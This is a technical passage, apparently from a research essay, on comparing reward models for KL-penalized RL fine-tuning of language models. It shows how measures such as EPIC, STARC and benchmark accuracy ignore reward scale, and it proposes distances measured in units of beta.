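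| The maximum-entropy policy at a fixed temperature | Potential shaping; changes that keep each action's expected reward |

STARC treats two rewards as equal under the conditions in the middle row. For an agent trained with an entropy bonus, two rewards are equivalent only under the conditions in the bottom row, which don't allow rescaling.

The bottom row also covers the KL penalty, because

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = E[r + β·log π_ref] + β·H(π)

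Training on r with a KL penalty is therefore the same as maximum-entropy training on r + β·log π_ref at temperature β. The resulting policy determines r up to the two changes in the bottom row. If we consider only the responses to one prompt, it determines r up to an added constant.

In the two-response example with β = 1, r and 5·r are at distance 0 under EPIC and STARC, but they lead to probabilities of 0.232 and 0.943 for the better response. Under the penalized objective, the regret of a policy π relative to the optimal policy π* is β·KL(π‖π*). This follows from the earlier derivation of the optimal policy, and *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states it as a lemma. If the developer meant r, the policy trained on 5·r scores −1.015 and the optimal policy scores 0.159, so the regret is 1.17. The policy trained on 5·r also does worse than the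 untrained reference, which scores 0.1.

These measures can also place two rewards far apart when they lead to nearly the same policy. For example, 0.01·r and −0.01·r are as far apart as the measures allow, but at β = 1 they lead to probabilities of 10.1% and 9.9%, because both rewards are too small to move the policy much. So at a fixed β, the distance between two rewards doesn't reliably show whether they lead to similar policies.

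With only two responses, these measures can show only whether two rewards favour the same one. When several rewards are added together, comparing them one at a time doesn't show whether the totals favour the same response. Suppose two developers score responses A and B from the earlier example for helpfulness and safety. Their safety models are identical, but the second developer's helpfulness scores are ten times as large. Each model is at distance 0 from its counterpart, but the first developer's totals favour B and the second's favour A, so the totals are at the maximum distance.

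Even unlimited noiseless choices between lotteries would not determine the scale of a learned reward, although they would bring its STARC distance from the true reward to 0. The policy that the developer gets at a fixed β depends on that scale, so it would also remain undetermined.

### When ignoring scale is right

Multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number preserves the optimum, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also notes, so r and 5·r have the same regularization path. If a developer retunes β for each reward or trains with a fixed KL budget, the same policies are available under both rewards, so the correct distance between the rewards is 0.

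STARC's guarantee also applies under a KL budget. Let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies within the budget for the first and second reward. Because both meet the same limit, π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ under the second reward. This is the condition in the definition of soundness, so π₂ loses at most U·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d relative to π₁ under the first reward. EPIC's original theorem covers only fully optimal policies, but Skalse, Motwani and their co-authors extended it to all pairs of policies, again with ‖R‖ in place of the range.

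A weaker guarantee holds at a fixed β. Training on the second reward never lowers the expected value of that reward below the reference policy's. By soundness, if the distance between the two rewards is small, the trained policy can therefore be at most slightly worse than the reference under the first reward, ignoring the KL penalty. A small distance does not limit how much the trained policy differs from the one the first reward would have produced, or its regret under the penalized objective. In the example with 5·r, both are nonzero even though the distance is 0.

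Even with a budget, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful, because it compares the loss with the range of returns over all policies. Suppose that range is 1 point, but the rewards of the reference policy's own responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 0.01. By the limit that Aouad and colleagues use, a policy within a budget of 2 nats can then gain at most 0.02, so a guarantee of losing no more than 0.1 is useless. Completeness doesn't carry over either, since two rewards may disagree only about responses that no policy within the budget often gives.

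### Benchmark scores and trained results

Developers of language models rarely compute EPIC or STARC. They usually pick reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly. Accuracy ignores more than scale, since any increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) mainly study a quantity that measures that ignore scale leave out, the variance of the reward over the current policy's responses. They prove that, other things being equal, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly if the variance is low enough.

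In their main experiment, a large reward model stood in for the truth. They trained other reward models on its preferences, using different shares of responses from the policy itself. They also compressed the true reward so that it ranked all responses correctly but barely separated them. Some of the rewards were:

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
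| Learned, only from the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy's own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, none from the policy's own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

A 2.8-billion-parameter model improved much more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate rewards. Over the first pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. For about the first two passes, a learned reward worked better than the true one. With longer training, the true reward did better, as the policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving or got worse. Policies trained on accurate rewards also usually reached a given true reward with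 less KL divergence.

Razin and colleagues first normalized all the rewards to a common scale, so scale alone does not explain this. The remaining differences come from which responses have widely separated rewards. Suppose one reward gives gibberish −10, an acceptable answer 0 and a good answer 1, while another gives −10, 0 and 0.1. If the coverage distribution weights the three equally, the EPIC distance is only 0.04. But if the reference policy gives acceptable answers 90% of the time, good ones 10% and gibberish practically never, only the acceptable and good answers matter, and on those the second reward is the first divided by 10. At β = 0.2, training on the first reward raises the share of good answers to 94.3%, while training on the second raises it to 15.5%.

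The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose scores on a standard benchmark ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and none was best for every language model. The lowest-scoring reward model's rewards had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it increased those rewards the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise accordingly.

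*RewardBench 2* (2025), a later benchmark, found that accuracy strongly predicts results when a system samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. This selection depends only on the order of the scores, so increasing transformations don't affect it. For reinforcement learning, the same paper describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, because results also depend on the training setup. It recommends applying a good reward model's recipe in one's own setup instead of reusing the finished model.

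*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two language-model judges that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, one policy kept improving and the other collapsed. This shows that accuracy is a poor predictor of how the trained policy performs, but it isn't evidence about scale. The paper's remedy concerns the reasons the judges give for their verdicts.

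### Measures that keep the scale

The most direct repair is to skip the division by a norm and measure differences in units of β. Let w be the range of r₂ − r₁ over the responses to a prompt, that is, its largest value minus its smallest. If π₁ and π₂ are the optimal policies for the two rewards at the same β, a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives

KL(π₂‖π₁) ≤ w²/(8β²)

so the regret under the first penalized objective is at most w²/(8β). For r and 5·r at β = 1, w is 4 and the limit is 2, compared with the actual 1.17. For r and 1.1·r, the limit is 0.00125. Adding a constant to either reward doesn't affect w. A single badly scored response can make w huge, which is sometimes appropriate, since one overrated piece of gibberish can take over a policy.

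The STARC experiments included distances without the normalizing division, and the STARC paper attributes their poor results to that omission. But the experiments measured regret without any penalty, where scale is irrelevant by definition. The results are therefore not evidence for or against using such a distance for KL-penalized training.

One can also compare the trained policies. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends the penalized return as a single number that summarizes the trade-off between reward and KL, but this summary applies to only one coefficient. At β = 1, the policy with a probability of 0.232 has a higher penalized return (0.159) than the one with 0.943 (−1.015). At β = 0.2, the order reverses, with returns of 0.217 and 0.551 respectively.

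Any comparison across prompts should also centre the scores by subtracting each prompt's mean. For example, one model might give scores of 0 and 1 to the two responses for each of two prompts, while another gives 0 and 1 on the first prompt but 10 and 11 on the second. Both lead to the same policy, but the correlation of the raw scores is 0.10 and the distance is 0.67. Centring reduces the distance to 0. STARC's canonical form centres scores this way when an episode consists of one response, because V is then the prompt's average reward. The tests of that form used small random environments and a robot arm, not language models.

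A comparison that centres the scores should not also divide them by each prompt's standard deviation unless the training code does. If the second model instead gives 0 and 5 on the second prompt, the distance between its centred scores and the first model's is 0.29. Dividing prompt by prompt would hide this difference, which affects the policy under a fixed β and under a KL budget shared between prompts.

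More generally, a developer can apply the training code's normalizer to both rewards before comparing them in units of β. With GRPO's division by each prompt's standard deviation, r and 5·r then correctly count as the same. When there are several rewards, the comparison must also follow the code's order of operations. In the example above, A and B tie for both developers if the code normalizes helpfulness and safety separately before adding them, but the developers' totals still rank A and B in opposite orders if it adds first. Razin and colleagues used a simple version of this step when they put rewards on a common scale, but they did so to compare variances, not to test a distance. A normalizer that uses the policy's current responses also changes during training, so a comparison made at the start may not stay valid.

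Comparing policies at equal KL divergence has the most experimental support. It removes the arbitrary scale without assuming anything about β. It can be done without reinforcement learning, by sampling responses from the reference policy, weighting them by exp(r/β), and adjusting β separately for each reward until the KL divergence reaches the chosen budget. Aouad and colleagues tested their scaling law this way, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. The law held for reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and with noisy labels.

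The method needs a trusted judge, and the number of samples limits the KL divergence it can reach. With 8,192 responses per prompt, the maximum is log 8,192, or about 9 nats, reached by putting all the weight on one response. Comparing rewards at equal KL shows which is better once someone has tuned the penalty. A developer who swaps reward models without changing β needs to know how far the policy will move, which the distances in units of β indicate.
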